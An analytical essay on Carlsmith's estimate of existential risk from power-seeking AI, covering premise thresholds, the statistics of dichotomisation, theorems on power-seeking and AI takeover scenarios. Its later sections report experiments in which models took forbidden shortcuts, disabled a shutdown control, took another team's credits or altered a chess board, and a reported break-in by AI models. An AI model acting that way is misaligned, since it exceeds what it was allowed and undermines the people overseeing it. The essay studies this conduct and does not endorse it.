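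Several reviewers still wanted a clearer explanation of where the threshold was. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, asked for a clearer account of strategic awareness. The philosopher David Thorstad asked the same about agentic planning, and wanted to know how broad a system's strategic awareness had to be. An anonymous computer scientist had reservations about the definition of APS systems as a whole, while a software engineer, also anonymous, wanted less precision. All of these reviewers also gave probabilities, so some of the disagreement between their estimates may come from interpreting the terms differently.

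Carlsmith accepts that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. He argues that one person trying to reach a view can stick to a single interpretation. That is a fair defence for someone reasoning alone, who only needs to be consistent. But he also published the numbers to help people disagree productively, and for that, readers need to share an interpretation. He thought the overall probability of permanent disempowerment was less ambiguous than the premises. Garfinkel found even the idea of disempowerment fuzzy. He could see a case both for and against saying that humanity has lost power in the world of Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em*, where emulated human minds dominate.

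### When the cut-off moves between premises

Holding a reading fixed is hard because the reasons for believing one premise may concern a different degree of agency from the reasons for believing the next. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes this objection to a common form of the argument for AI risk. The argument first claims that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are valuable and because training may produce them unintentionally. It then claims that goal-directed systems would be disastrous unless their goals were very close to ours. Grace replies that the goal-directedness in the first claim may not be the kind that makes the second claim true.

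The second claim is strongest for a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever best serves one fixed set of preferences, given its beliefs. Such a system has a reason to control anything that could affect the outcome. No physical system fully qualifies, because the necessary computation is intractable. Grace imagines a spectrum that runs from an ordinary thermostat to one that also operates the windows and, much further along, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

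Grace thinks much of the demand could be for what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which make an outcome far more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. One example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. A more capable example is a system that tries to make Walmart profitable. It would forecast and strategise as a good executive does, but wouldn't develop technology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't make that part of its pattern of behaviour. If stronger maximisers tend to produce nasty surprises, customers have a reason not to buy them. She notes that employers, too, often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules.

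The objection is, in effect, that the cut-off changes between premises. Usefulness and training may be good evidence that systems will reach some modest degree of goal-directedness, while the argument about disaster may hold only from some higher degree. In the river example from the start, the same mistake would be to multiply the 30% chance of the river reaching four metres by the 50% chance of the levee breaking at five, which gives 15% when the right answer is 6%. The mismatch is easy to see there because the heights are stated, but harder to notice when both premises use the same word, "goal-directed".

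Grace adds that a single scale may be too simple, because how consistently a system evaluates its options could be a separate dimension from its tendency to modify itself to become more consistent. If making systems useful makes them more consistent, but the danger depends on their tendency to modify themselves in this way, raising the cut-off in the opening premise won't fix the argument.

The objection applies less to Carlsmith's argument than to the one Grace attacks, because Carlsmith uses the APS label in every premise and doesn't assume utility maximisation. But his 80% probability for the incentives premise rests mainly on the usefulness of planning and strategic awareness. If modest planners can provide most of that usefulness, the 80% is well supported for them but less so for the ambitious planners that the later premises bring to mind.

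Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein answered Grace by grading the difficulty of a system's objective rather than how goal-directed the system is. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved, regardless of how it works internally. (If an AI only gives advice, they count the AI and the people who follow it as one system.) People will certainly want such systems, and how dangerous the systems are depends on how hard their objectives are. They agree that driving a car from one place to another doesn't take a dangerous system. But a system that reliably achieves something humanity currently can't must, almost by definition, find a new way to do it, and they expect most new ways to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect objectives to keep getting harder because, for example, an AI that places advertisements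 well enough to win an election is no longer enough once the other party has one too.

This removes the shift in meaning, because demand and danger now both depend on the difficulty of the objective. The step from "new" to "dangerous" is still doubtful. Proving a long-open conjecture takes a new route to something nobody could do before, but it requires no power over anybody. Preventing everyone else from building a destructive AI, one of Jenner and Treutlein's examples, almost certainly does require such power. They say that their view of how such objectives would turn out rests on fuzzy intuitions rather than quantitative arguments. They also set timing aside and ask whether the danger comes eventually, so their reply gives less support to a premise with a date, such as Carlsmith's 2070.

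### Is the first premise already true?

Carlsmith's first premise requires only that building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models in late 2026, is a reasonable test case, although some of the evidence comes from other recent models. Each of the three readings below is compatible with Carlsmith's text or with the stricter threshold he preferred.

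| | Weak reading | Middle reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Beats the best humans at some narrow part of research or hacking | Almost fully automates one whole field, at a level above the best humans | Does roughly any task better and more cheaply than people |
| Agentic planning | Plans within a single episode, as AlphaGo does | Completes most day-long pieces of work without help | Keeps a plan going for months against people who resist it |
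| Strategic awareness | Answers questions about power as well as most adults, and can use the answers in a plan | Answers as well as a specialist, and regularly uses the answers in plans | Predicts the effects of gaining power accurately in unfamiliar situations |
| True in late 2026? | Yes | Disputed | No |

On the weak reading, the premise is true. The model can pursue an objective through a sequence of actions, which goes beyond writing out a plan for somebody else, as GPT-3 did. It can discuss computing power and shutdown at least as well as most people. The break-in at Hugging Face in July suggests that OpenAI's models can also act on their understanding of what they would gain from access to another company's computers. Such models are also capable enough, since they do much routine coding faster than any human programmer.

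The middle reading is harder, partly because the measures of planning disagree. METR's time horizons suggest that a leading model can complete most eight-hour tasks of the kind METR tests, but OpenAI's agents need help with most of the company's own research tasks of four to eight hours. Naam trusts data from real work more, because tests with automatic scoring favour clearly defined tasks. He adds that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents can do with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Seizing power is messy work, so his preference seems right for a premise about it.

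On the middle reading, whether AI counts as capable depends on the field. In AI research, the models that Kinniment and colleagues tested fell short in judgement, although Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study according to which AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. That would be an enormous contribution but not almost full automation, because the company would still need its researchers. Hacking is a better candidate, because models have improved most on tasks where a computer can check success, and a computer can check whether a break-in worked. Carlsmith requires superiority on only "some set of tasks", so hacking alone could satisfy the capability condition.

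On the strict reading, the premise is false for now. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of an employee's standard at one research organisation, so it can't yet do roughly every job better than people. No published time horizon was measured on months of work against determined opposition.

A forecaster who adopts the weak reading would raise the first premise from 65% to 100%, and the incentives premise to 100% as well, since companies are already building and selling such systems. Leaving Carlsmith's other four credences unchanged would then nearly double the estimate, from 5.1% to 9.9%, without any new evidence that AI is dangerous. Those four should be lower on the weak reading, because he set them in 2021 for systems he thought did not exist yet, and they would now also have to cover GPT-6.2 Astra and many milder systems. On the strict reading, they should probably be higher, and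 the first premise is still a forecast. On the middle reading, two people could accept every test result given here and still disagree about whether the first premise has come true.

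## What one cut-off discards

A forecaster who replaces a scale of planning depth with a yes-or-no label for deep planners no longer distinguishes between systems on the same side of the cut-off. An example with invented numbers is enough to measure how much information this loses. Statisticians have long studied the same loss in data about patients and survey respondents.

### Five levels of planning depth

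Suppose a forecaster divides planning depth into five levels, from very shallow (level 1) to very deep (level 5). For each level, the forecaster estimates the probability that the deepest planners in use will be at that level by a fixed date, and the probability of a catastrophe if they are. The catastrophe estimates, ordered by level, form the risk curve.

| Level | Probability | Risk at that level | Probability × risk |
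|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 25% | 12% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.9% |

None of these figures is an estimate about real AI, and the real curve may have a different shape. The total risk, 8.9%, is the average of the risks, weighted by the probabilities:

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + p₅r₅ = Σ pᵢrᵢ

If the forecaster measures depth in hours instead of levels, an integral replaces the sum:

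R = ∫ r(x) f(x) dx

Here r(x) is the risk if the deepest planners can plan x hours ahead, and f(x) is the forecaster's probability distribution over x.

### Risk below the cut-off

Suppose the forecaster chooses the true-or-false premise "the deepest planners will be at level 4 or above". The pass probability, the probability that the premise is true, is 25% + 15% = 40%. The conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if the premise is true, is (3.0% + 4.5%) / 40% = 18.75%. Multiplying the two gives 7.5%. This excludes the other 1.4 percentage points of the total risk, which come from levels 1 to 3, below the cut-off. Those levels have a combined probability of 60% and an average risk of about 2.3%.

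In general, for a cut-off c,

R = P(x ≥ c) × (average risk at or above c) + P(x < c) × (average risk below c)

This equation holds for every cut-off, so a forecaster who keeps both parts still gets 8.9%. But a list of premises like the one in Carlsmith's estimate has no second part. It multiplies along the path on which every premise is true and adds nothing for the futures in which one is false. The 7.5% is therefore a lower bound on the forecaster's own total. (It isn't a lower bound on the real danger, because the forecaster's probabilities could all be too high.)

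Carlsmith makes this point about his own estimate, calling figures based on his premises "lower bounds". They leave out risks such as power-seeking by systems that fall short of the APS label, systems built out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, and systems deployed by accident even though they don't look attractive to deploy. Even so, he writes that he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of the premises was false. The forecaster in the example would be too, since learning that nothing will reach level 4 lowers their estimate of the risk from 8.9% to 2.3%.

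The missing part is easier to overlook when the premises are restated as ways for things to go well. Carlsmith also did this, and arrived at a probability of about 95% of avoiding "scenarios like the one discussed in the report". That wording is careful, but a reader could easily take the 95% as the chance of avoiding any catastrophe from power-seeking AI. In the example, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by deep planners is 92.5%, but the chance of avoiding any catastrophe is 91.1%.

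### Differences on the same side

Keeping both parts preserves the total but still hides that the risk at level 5 is two and a half times the risk at level 4. One measure of how well a description separates dangerous futures from safer ones is the variance of the risk, which is the average squared difference between each level's risk and the overall 8.9%, weighted by the levels' probabilities. With all five levels, the variance is 96.8 (in squared percentage points). If the forecaster knows only whether the level is at least 4, the risk is either 2.3% or 18.75%, and the variance is 64.7, or 67% of the five-level figure.

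| Cut-off | Average risk below | Average risk at or above | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 0.7% | 12.4% | 30% |
| Level 4 | 2.3% | 18.75% | 67% |
| Level 5 | 5.2% | 30% | 81% |

With the cut-off at level 4, about 95% of the lost variance comes from treating levels 4 and 5 alike. Levels 1, 2 and 3 differ so little in risk that combining them loses almost no variance. A cut-off at level 5 keeps the most variance because it isolates the most dangerous level, but it also leaves the most risk below the line, 4.4 of the 8.9 points. A forecaster who reports only the product leaves out that risk.

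The lost variance matters to anyone who uses the estimate to choose a policy. Suppose a treaty would keep at level 4 every system that would otherwise have reached level 5. By the forecaster's curve, this lowers the total risk from 8.9% to 6.2%, but the probability that the deepest planners will be at level 4 or above is still 40%. Someone who has only the 40% and the 18.75%, and doesn't change the 18.75%, will conclude that the treaty doesn't reduce the risk.

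### Learning from new evidence

The same mistake can happen when evidence arrives. Suppose new test results show that planning is improving faster than expected, and the forecaster changes the probabilities of the five levels to 5%, 10%, 25%, 30% and 30%. The risk at each level stays the same. The new total is

0.0% + 0.1% + 1.0% + 3.6% + 9.0% = 13.7%

A second forecaster has kept only the yes-or-no premise and the average risk on each side of it. The forecaster correctly raises the pass probability from 40% to 60% but does not change the averages, and gets 60% × 18.75% + 40% × 2.3% = 12.2%. The estimate rises by 3.3 points when it should have risen by 4.8. Someone who reports only the first product, 60% × 18.75%, gets 11.25%.

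The shortfall arises because the evidence also changed the mix of levels on each side of the cut-off. Among futures at level 4 or above, level 5 accounted for 15 of the 40 points of probability before the evidence and 30 of 60 after it. The conditional risk for these futures should therefore rise from 18.75% to 21%, which accounts for most of the missing 1.5 points. Updating only the pass probability is correct only if the evidence leaves the average risk on each side unchanged. News of faster progress in planning will rarely do that, because whatever makes level 4 more likely usually makes level 5 more likely too.

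A cut-off can also make a forecaster react too strongly. If five points of probability move from level 3 to level 4, the total should rise by 0.4 points. The second forecaster adds 0.8, because they treat every move across the cut-off as a rise from 2.3% to 18.75%. If ten points move from level 4 to level 5, the total should rise by 1.8 points, but the second forecaster doesn't change their total.

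Underreaction is worst once a premise has come true. On the weak reading of Carlsmith's first premise, its probability is already 100%, so the more than fivefold growth in METR's 50% time horizon between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 can't raise it. That growth can affect the estimate only if the forecaster revises the later premises, and nothing in the list prompts them to do so.

### What statisticians found

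Turning a measured quantity into two groups is called dichotomisation. In psychology and medicine, researchers often divide people into "high" and "low" at the median, the value that half of them exceed. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated how much this weakens a correlation. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to two variables) with correlation r, the first explains r² of the variance in the second. Splitting the first quantity at its median reduces that to (2/π)r², or about 0.64r².

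1. Let X be a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the outcome be Y = rX + noise. The noise is unrelated to X and just large enough to give Y a variance of 1. X then explains r² of the variance in Y.
2. Replace X with D, which is +1 when X is above the median and −1 when it is below. D also has mean 0 and variance 1, so its correlation with X is the average of D × X. That product is always the size of X without its sign, |X|.
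3. The average of |X| is 2∫xφ(x)dx from zero to infinity, where φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the normal curve. Since xφ(x) is the derivative of −φ(x), the integral equals φ(0) = 1/√(2π). The average is therefore 2/√(2π) = √(2/π), or about 0.798.
4. D is related to Y only through X, so the correlation between D and Y is 0.798r. Squaring it gives (2/π)r², or about 0.637r².

This is the same calculation as in the five-level example. The upper half of X averages 0.798 and the lower half averages −0.798. The variance of those two averages is 0.637, compared with 1 for X.

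For a split at any other point, Cohen replaces 0.798 with h/√(p(1 − p)), where h is the height of the normal curve at the cut and p is the proportion of people on one side. A split half a standard deviation from the mean keeps 58% of the explained variance. A split at one standard deviation, which researchers often choose to pick out clear-cut cases, keeps 44%, and a split at one and a half keeps 27%.

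In the five-level example, the most extreme cut-off keeps the most variance. This is the opposite of Cohen's pattern because he assumed that the outcome rises in a straight line, while the example's risk rises steeply at the top. The cut-off at level 4 keeps 67%, which is close to his 64% only by coincidence. Working out how much a particular cut-off discards requires some idea of the risk curve.

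Cohen also expressed the loss as wasted data. In a study of 80 people with a true correlation of 0.30, a researcher has a 78% chance of detecting the relationship. A median split lowers the chance to 57%, the same as in a study of 50 people without the split. This part of his argument has no direct counterpart in forecasts of catastrophe, because nobody has a sample of catastrophes to analyse, but the loss of distinctions applies to them too.

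*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) illustrates what a median split discards, using four people, A, B, C and D, in order of their scores. B and C have similar scores but fall on opposite sides of the median, so the split treats them as different. A and B are further apart, yet the split treats them as equal. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) makes the same criticism of medical research, and adds that splitting patients into two groups can seriously understate how much risk varies between them.

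Data from a trial of a treatment for a liver disease show how much information a cut-off can discard. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, reanalysed the records of 207 patients, 105 of whom had died. Their model explained 46.5% of the variation in survival when they split age and bilirubin (a pigment that accumulates in the blood when the liver fails) at the medians, and 60.8% when they kept both as continuous measurements. They also tried the bilirubin cut-off that best separated the patients statistically. Patients above it appeared to die at 4.2 times the rate of those below, but smooth curves fitted to the same data showed a much wider range of risk and no jump at the cut-off.

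### Splitting two things at once

Estimates of AI catastrophe often apply cut-offs to other quantities besides planning depth. Carlsmith's fourth premise divides damage at $1 trillion, so an AI failure that costs $900 billion counts the same as one that costs nothing, and $10 trillion counts the same as $1.1 trillion. According to MacCallum and colleagues, splitting both the cause and the outcome at their means shrinks a correlation of r to 2 arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.26, and the explained variance falls from 16% to about 7%.

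Splitting two correlated variables can even make one appear to have an effect it doesn't have. MacCallum and colleagues constructed data on 100 cases in which an outcome depended on only the first of two variables, which had a correlation of 0.50 with each other. An analysis of the full measurements correctly showed no effect of the second variable. After they split both variables at the median, the second appeared to have a statistically significant effect.

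Suppose risk depended only on planning depth, and deeper planners also tended to know more about themselves. Among systems labelled "deep planners", those with more self-knowledge would on average plan more deeply, and so be more dangerous. A forecaster who had only yes-or-no labels for the two properties might conclude that self-knowledge adds to the risk.

### Defences of splitting

Many researchers split variables into groups without defending the choice. MacCallum and colleagues checked 958 articles published in three psychology journals from 1998 to 2000 and found that 110 split at least one measured quantity. Only a fifth of those gave any reason. For *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization*, DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci (2009) asked researchers why they do it. Some said that groups are easier to analyse and present, and some that they fit their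 theories better. Both reasons could apply to AI risk, where "will there be agentic planners?" is easier to debate than a probability distribution over hours.

Splitting loses nothing if everything on the same side of the line has the same risk. If the risk in the example were 2% at levels 1 to 3 and 19% at levels 4 and 5, a cut-off at level 4 would keep all the variance, and a forecaster could safely update the pass probability alone. Cohen accepted that splitting can strengthen a correlation when the relationship is a step, but thought such cases were uncommon in the behavioural sciences and better handled by fitting a curve to the full data. Evans (2024), in *Dichotomisation (1)*, doesn't expect them to occur in his own field at all. Steps are more plausible for AI than for personality scores, but a forecaster who relies on one should give a reason to expect it at that level.

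A related defence is that the cut-off separates real groups. MacCallum and colleagues accept a split if a statistical analysis finds two distinct types with a clear boundary between them, or if many people score exactly zero, as with cigarettes smoked per day. A cut-off between systems that don't plan at all and systems that plan a little would resemble the line between non-smokers and smokers. That line treats one cigarette a day like forty, and the planning cut-off would likewise treat all systems that plan alike, although most of the disagreement about AI risk concerns those systems.

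Even real groups can be poor substitutes for a measurement. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on sex and gender in health research, simulated studies that used "male" or "female" in place of measured traits such as testosterone in children. These studies lost 30% to 80% of their power to detect an effect when the groups' averages were at most 1.2 standard deviations apart. The loss disappeared only when the groups were far apart and the trait had a very strong effect.

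A wide probability distribution describes a noisy measurement better than a yes or a no, because a cut-off keeps the original error and adds more. A forecaster might take METR's wide confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as a reason to say only that the model's horizon is "long". MacCallum and colleagues tested the effect of such a split by simulating scores with random error for 10,000 people. Real differences accounted for 80% of the variance in the scores before a median split and between 50% and 60% after it, depending on how the researchers defined a real difference. The split added error because people near the median could land on the wrong side by chance.

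The marketing researchers Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues defended median splits in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties* (2015). They simulated 375 combinations of sample size and correlation, with 10,000 samples of each. Splitting a variable at its median weakened its apparent effect, typically by 20% to 30%, but distorted the effect of a second variable only if the two were correlated. They concluded that a split is acceptable when the variables are uncorrelated, as in an experiment that assigns people to conditions at random, and that researchers can make up for the weakened effect with larger samples. McClelland, Lynch and colleagues disputed these arguments in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015) and reported technical errors in the simulations. Iacobucci's team replied in *The median split* (2015), standing by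 the conclusion for uncorrelated variables. Whichever side is right, the defence is of little use for AI risk, because nobody assigns self-knowledge to AI systems at random and forecasters can't collect a larger sample of future outcomes.

The scarcity of data is a better argument for cut-offs. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, defends cut-offs that doctors choose in advance when few patients have had the outcome of interest. Estimating a whole curve from a few cases requires assumptions that the data can't support. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* also accepts that categories let researchers avoid strong assumptions about how a marker relates to risk, but warns that categorizing discards information. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so a five-point risk curve may look like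 false precision.

But a doctor who splits patients into two groups can count the deaths in each to get its average risk, without knowing the curve. Nobody can count catastrophes among worlds with deep planners, so to arrive at 18.75%, the forecaster has to imagine worlds at level 4 and level 5, judge how dangerous each is, and decide how much weight to give it. A forecaster who gives a single conditional risk relies on the same guesses as one who gives the whole curve, but doesn't state them.

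Cut-offs are easiest to defend when they guide a decision, such as whether a doctor should treat a patient. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* gives the example of the US armed forces, which use fixed test scores to decide who may enlist. Royston and colleagues accept that such decisions need categories, but they would first calculate each patient's risk from the full measurements and only then divide patients into groups. A company deciding whether to release a model could likewise estimate the risk from the model's full range of measured abilities, then compare the result with the highest risk it will accept.

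## Whether risk jumps or rises gradually with agency

A cut-off loses little information if the systems below it are about equally safe and the systems above it are about equally dangerous, so that risk jumps at the cut-off. Some arguments about AI imply such a jump, because a system either understands that power is useful or doesn't, and a takeover either succeeds or fails. Others imply that risk rises a little with each increase in planning depth or self-knowledge.

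Risk can rise gradually with agency even though catastrophe is a yes-or-no outcome. A chess player either wins a game or doesn't, but the probability of winning rises gradually with skill. The risk curve shows the probability of catastrophe, so anyone arguing for a jump has to explain why a small increase in agency would change that probability a lot.

### Reasons to expect a jump

A system can't deliberately seek power until it represents power as useful. Carlsmith made this point in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a written exchange with Nate Soares. He called strategic awareness "pretty crucial" to the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that agents with very different goals will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. If he is right, risk from deliberate power-seeking should be close to zero below some level of strategic awareness.

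But a system can understand the uses of one kind of power and not another. It might learn early that extra computing time would help it finish a job, and only much later be able to work out how to stop a government from turning it off. Each kind of power would then have its own threshold, and many small jumps in risk at different levels of agency would add up to something close to a gradual rise.

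Another reason to expect a jump is pressure towards coherence, meaning consistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle indefinitely, so the agent has a reason to repair its preferences. If each repair also made the agent better at finding the next one, agents above some level of coherence would keep becoming more coherent without outside help, while agents below it would stay where they were.

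Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it always makes an agent consistent. She imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences still run in a circle, from apples to bananas to pears and back to apples. Grace guesses that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones. She also points out that a house-tidying robot made of if-then rules would not be under this pressure, because none of its rules concern its own preferences. A tipping point of this kind would therefore depend on whether a system can modify itself, and a measure of planning depth might not detect it.

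A theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares implies a jump in the behaviour of a single agent. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) explains the model behind it, in which the universe consists of regions and the agent moves resources between them to maximise its total utility. Suppose humans live in one region, and the difference between the best and worst states of that region is worth at most c to the agent. If the agent can gain more than c by using the region's resources elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from it. With c = 10, the theorem doesn't settle what an agent that could gain 9 would do, but an agent that could gain 11 will take the resources. More capable agents can presumably gain more from the same resources, so a small increase in capability could switch an agent from leaving them alone to taking them. The level at which this happens depends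 on c, which nobody knows for a real system.

### Large damage that people could still correct

Soares expects a jump mainly because he thinks a small improvement in the quality of an AI's reasoning can greatly change what it achieves. In his example, an AI that gets 90% of the way through the reasoning needed to design nanomachines doesn't end up with machines that have 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually improve gradually even when they seem to either work or not. The first powered aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time before planes could fly the 1,600 or so miles needed to cross the Atlantic. He was more persuaded by another of Soares's examples, that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds can't.

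Soares concluded that few levels of capability would let an AI do a trillion dollars of damage without also letting it kill everyone. Whether he is right makes a large difference to the risk estimate. Given power-seeking that causes more than $1 trillion of damage, Carlsmith put the probability of permanent disempowerment at 40%, while Soares, choosing numbers off the cuff, put it at 95%. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising his figure.

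Carlsmith and Soares also discussed what would happen if an AI landed between the two levels. Carlsmith imagined one that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon before humans regained control by turning off the internet. He expected the response to include research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that this disaster might change the course of AI development, but predicted that it wouldn't happen because the range of capability it requires is too narrow.

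Soares's argument combines a claim about how steeply risk rises with agency and a claim about how quickly AI gains agency. If AI would cause correctable damage at only a few levels of agency, the risk curve is steep. If there are many such levels but AI passes through them quickly (he suggests that developers might pass the relevant threshold "in a weekend"), the curve can be gradual, but the AI systems that plan most deeply are unlikely to be at a middle level on any given date. In both cases, a yes-or-no cut-off loses little information, because few likely futures have a middling risk.

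Events since then are some evidence against very fast passage through the levels. GPT-5 had a time horizon of just over two hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, which came six months later, had one of about 12 hours. Researchers studied both. People could also correct the harm from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But nothing suggests that the break-in cost anywhere near a trillion dollars, so it is little evidence about how many levels lie between trillion-dollar damage and a takeover.

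### Reasons to expect a gradual rise

Grace's spectrum from a thermostat to a utility maximiser has no obvious point where one more improvement makes a system dangerous. Each improvement, such as control of the windows, adds another way to keep the room at the right temperature. Her weak pseudo-agents, which make an outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about, cover much of this range.

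She also gives a reason why planning depth in particular might add risk gradually. Somebody who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time acquiring resources to invest in better chess-playing. Power takes time to acquire and its benefits come later, so how much of it is worth seeking depends on how far ahead an agent's goals and plans extend. A system with an hour to finish a job might benefit from a second server, and one with a month might benefit from a bigger budget. Control of an industry would be worth seeking only for a system whose goals and plans extend over years.

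Soares replied to Grace that narrow systems that don't optimise can exist but won't matter. He is right that a few dangerous systems could be enough for a catastrophe, however many harmless ones there are. The five-level example allows for this by assigning risk according to the deepest planners in use. But the harmless systems could still affect how deep those planners are, because companies have less reason to build anything stronger if weak pseudo-agents can do most of the work that customers will pay for.

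Grace's point about forces and bars is often more useful than her spectrum. Commercial demand, training and coherence may all push AI towards goal-directedness, but each force has limited strength. Disaster also requires a certain amount of goal-directedness (the bar), which is more than a rock has and no more than a perfect utility maximiser has. Nobody has measured the forces or the bar, so identifying a force doesn't establish that it will push AI past the bar by a particular date. This argument is compatible with a jump in risk, because the bar could be perfectly sharp. It supports uncertainty about where the bar is, which also affects the risk curve.

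### How much power each argument predicts

An argument can show that AI systems would seek some power without showing that they would seek enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
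- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and hardly anybody tries to rule the world. The case for catastrophe needs AI systems to pursue power to that last extreme, and he argues that the leading arguments support only weaker claims.

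| Argument | What it supports, on Thorstad's account | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power is useful for most goals | Goal Realization | Agents have several goals and may not sacrifice the others for power |
| Theorem of Turner and colleagues | Goal Pursuit, for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown | A reason to seek power over people |
| Theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Agents take resources from regions they care too little about | A reason to expect AI to care too little about humans |
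| Training gives AI slightly wrong goals | Some misalignment is likely | A reason to expect goals so wrong that disempowering humanity seems acceptable |

The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, works by counting the reward assignments that lead an agent to each choice. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or enter a room where it can settle in any of n states. If n + 1 different rewards are assigned to these states at random, the highest is in the room with probability n/(n + 1), and a patient agent goes wherever the highest reward is. The agent therefore stays on in 75% of assignments when the room has three states and in 90% when it has nine.

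Thorstad objects that we can learn little about real agents by counting states. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that the agent would favour going there under most shuffles of its rewards. Either the danger has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being shut down, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that designers don't shuffle rewards at random. Suppose a decent person could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would rank one of the crimes first, but that doesn't mean the person narrowly avoided becoming a criminal.

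The theorem also can't show whether the tendency to avoid shutdown appears suddenly or gradually as planning improves. Its agents always choose the best available action, so it compares environments with more or fewer options rather than agents with more or less agency. Thorstad's criticism removes one reason for thinking that risk becomes high as soon as a system is goal-directed, but it doesn't show that risk rises gradually.

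His reply to the argument from slightly wrong goals is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when somebody described one, but it is little evidence of what a model would do in the middle of a task if it could finish only by breaking a rule.

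### Experiments on misbehaviour

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested that situation in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. Each task had eight versions, which varied one factor at a time. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

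| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Telling a model that success was critical, the change closest to giving it a stronger goal, made no difference. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team without approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, where AI agents playing chess against a powerful program sometimes altered the board in their favour, especially after being told they couldn't win by normal play.

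The differences between models were as large as the effect of blocking the route. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Flash and the more capable Pro had almost the same rate, so training probably mattered more here than capability. A forecaster couldn't use these results to plot risk against agency, because the models differ in many ways besides agency and the clearest effect came from changing the task.

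Explicit instructions have a stronger effect than emphasis. As a check, *SysAdmin* (2026) explicitly directed models towards instrumental goals, and power-seeking was then easy to detect. This confirms that the test can detect the behaviour, but it doesn't show how strong an ordinary goal has to be before a model seeks power without such direction.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, varied the length of the work. They asked whether models fail by consistently doing the same wrong thing, as a system with a wrong goal might, or by doing different things each time. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

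error = bias² + variance

A model has high bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and high variance if its answers change between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. It rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected.

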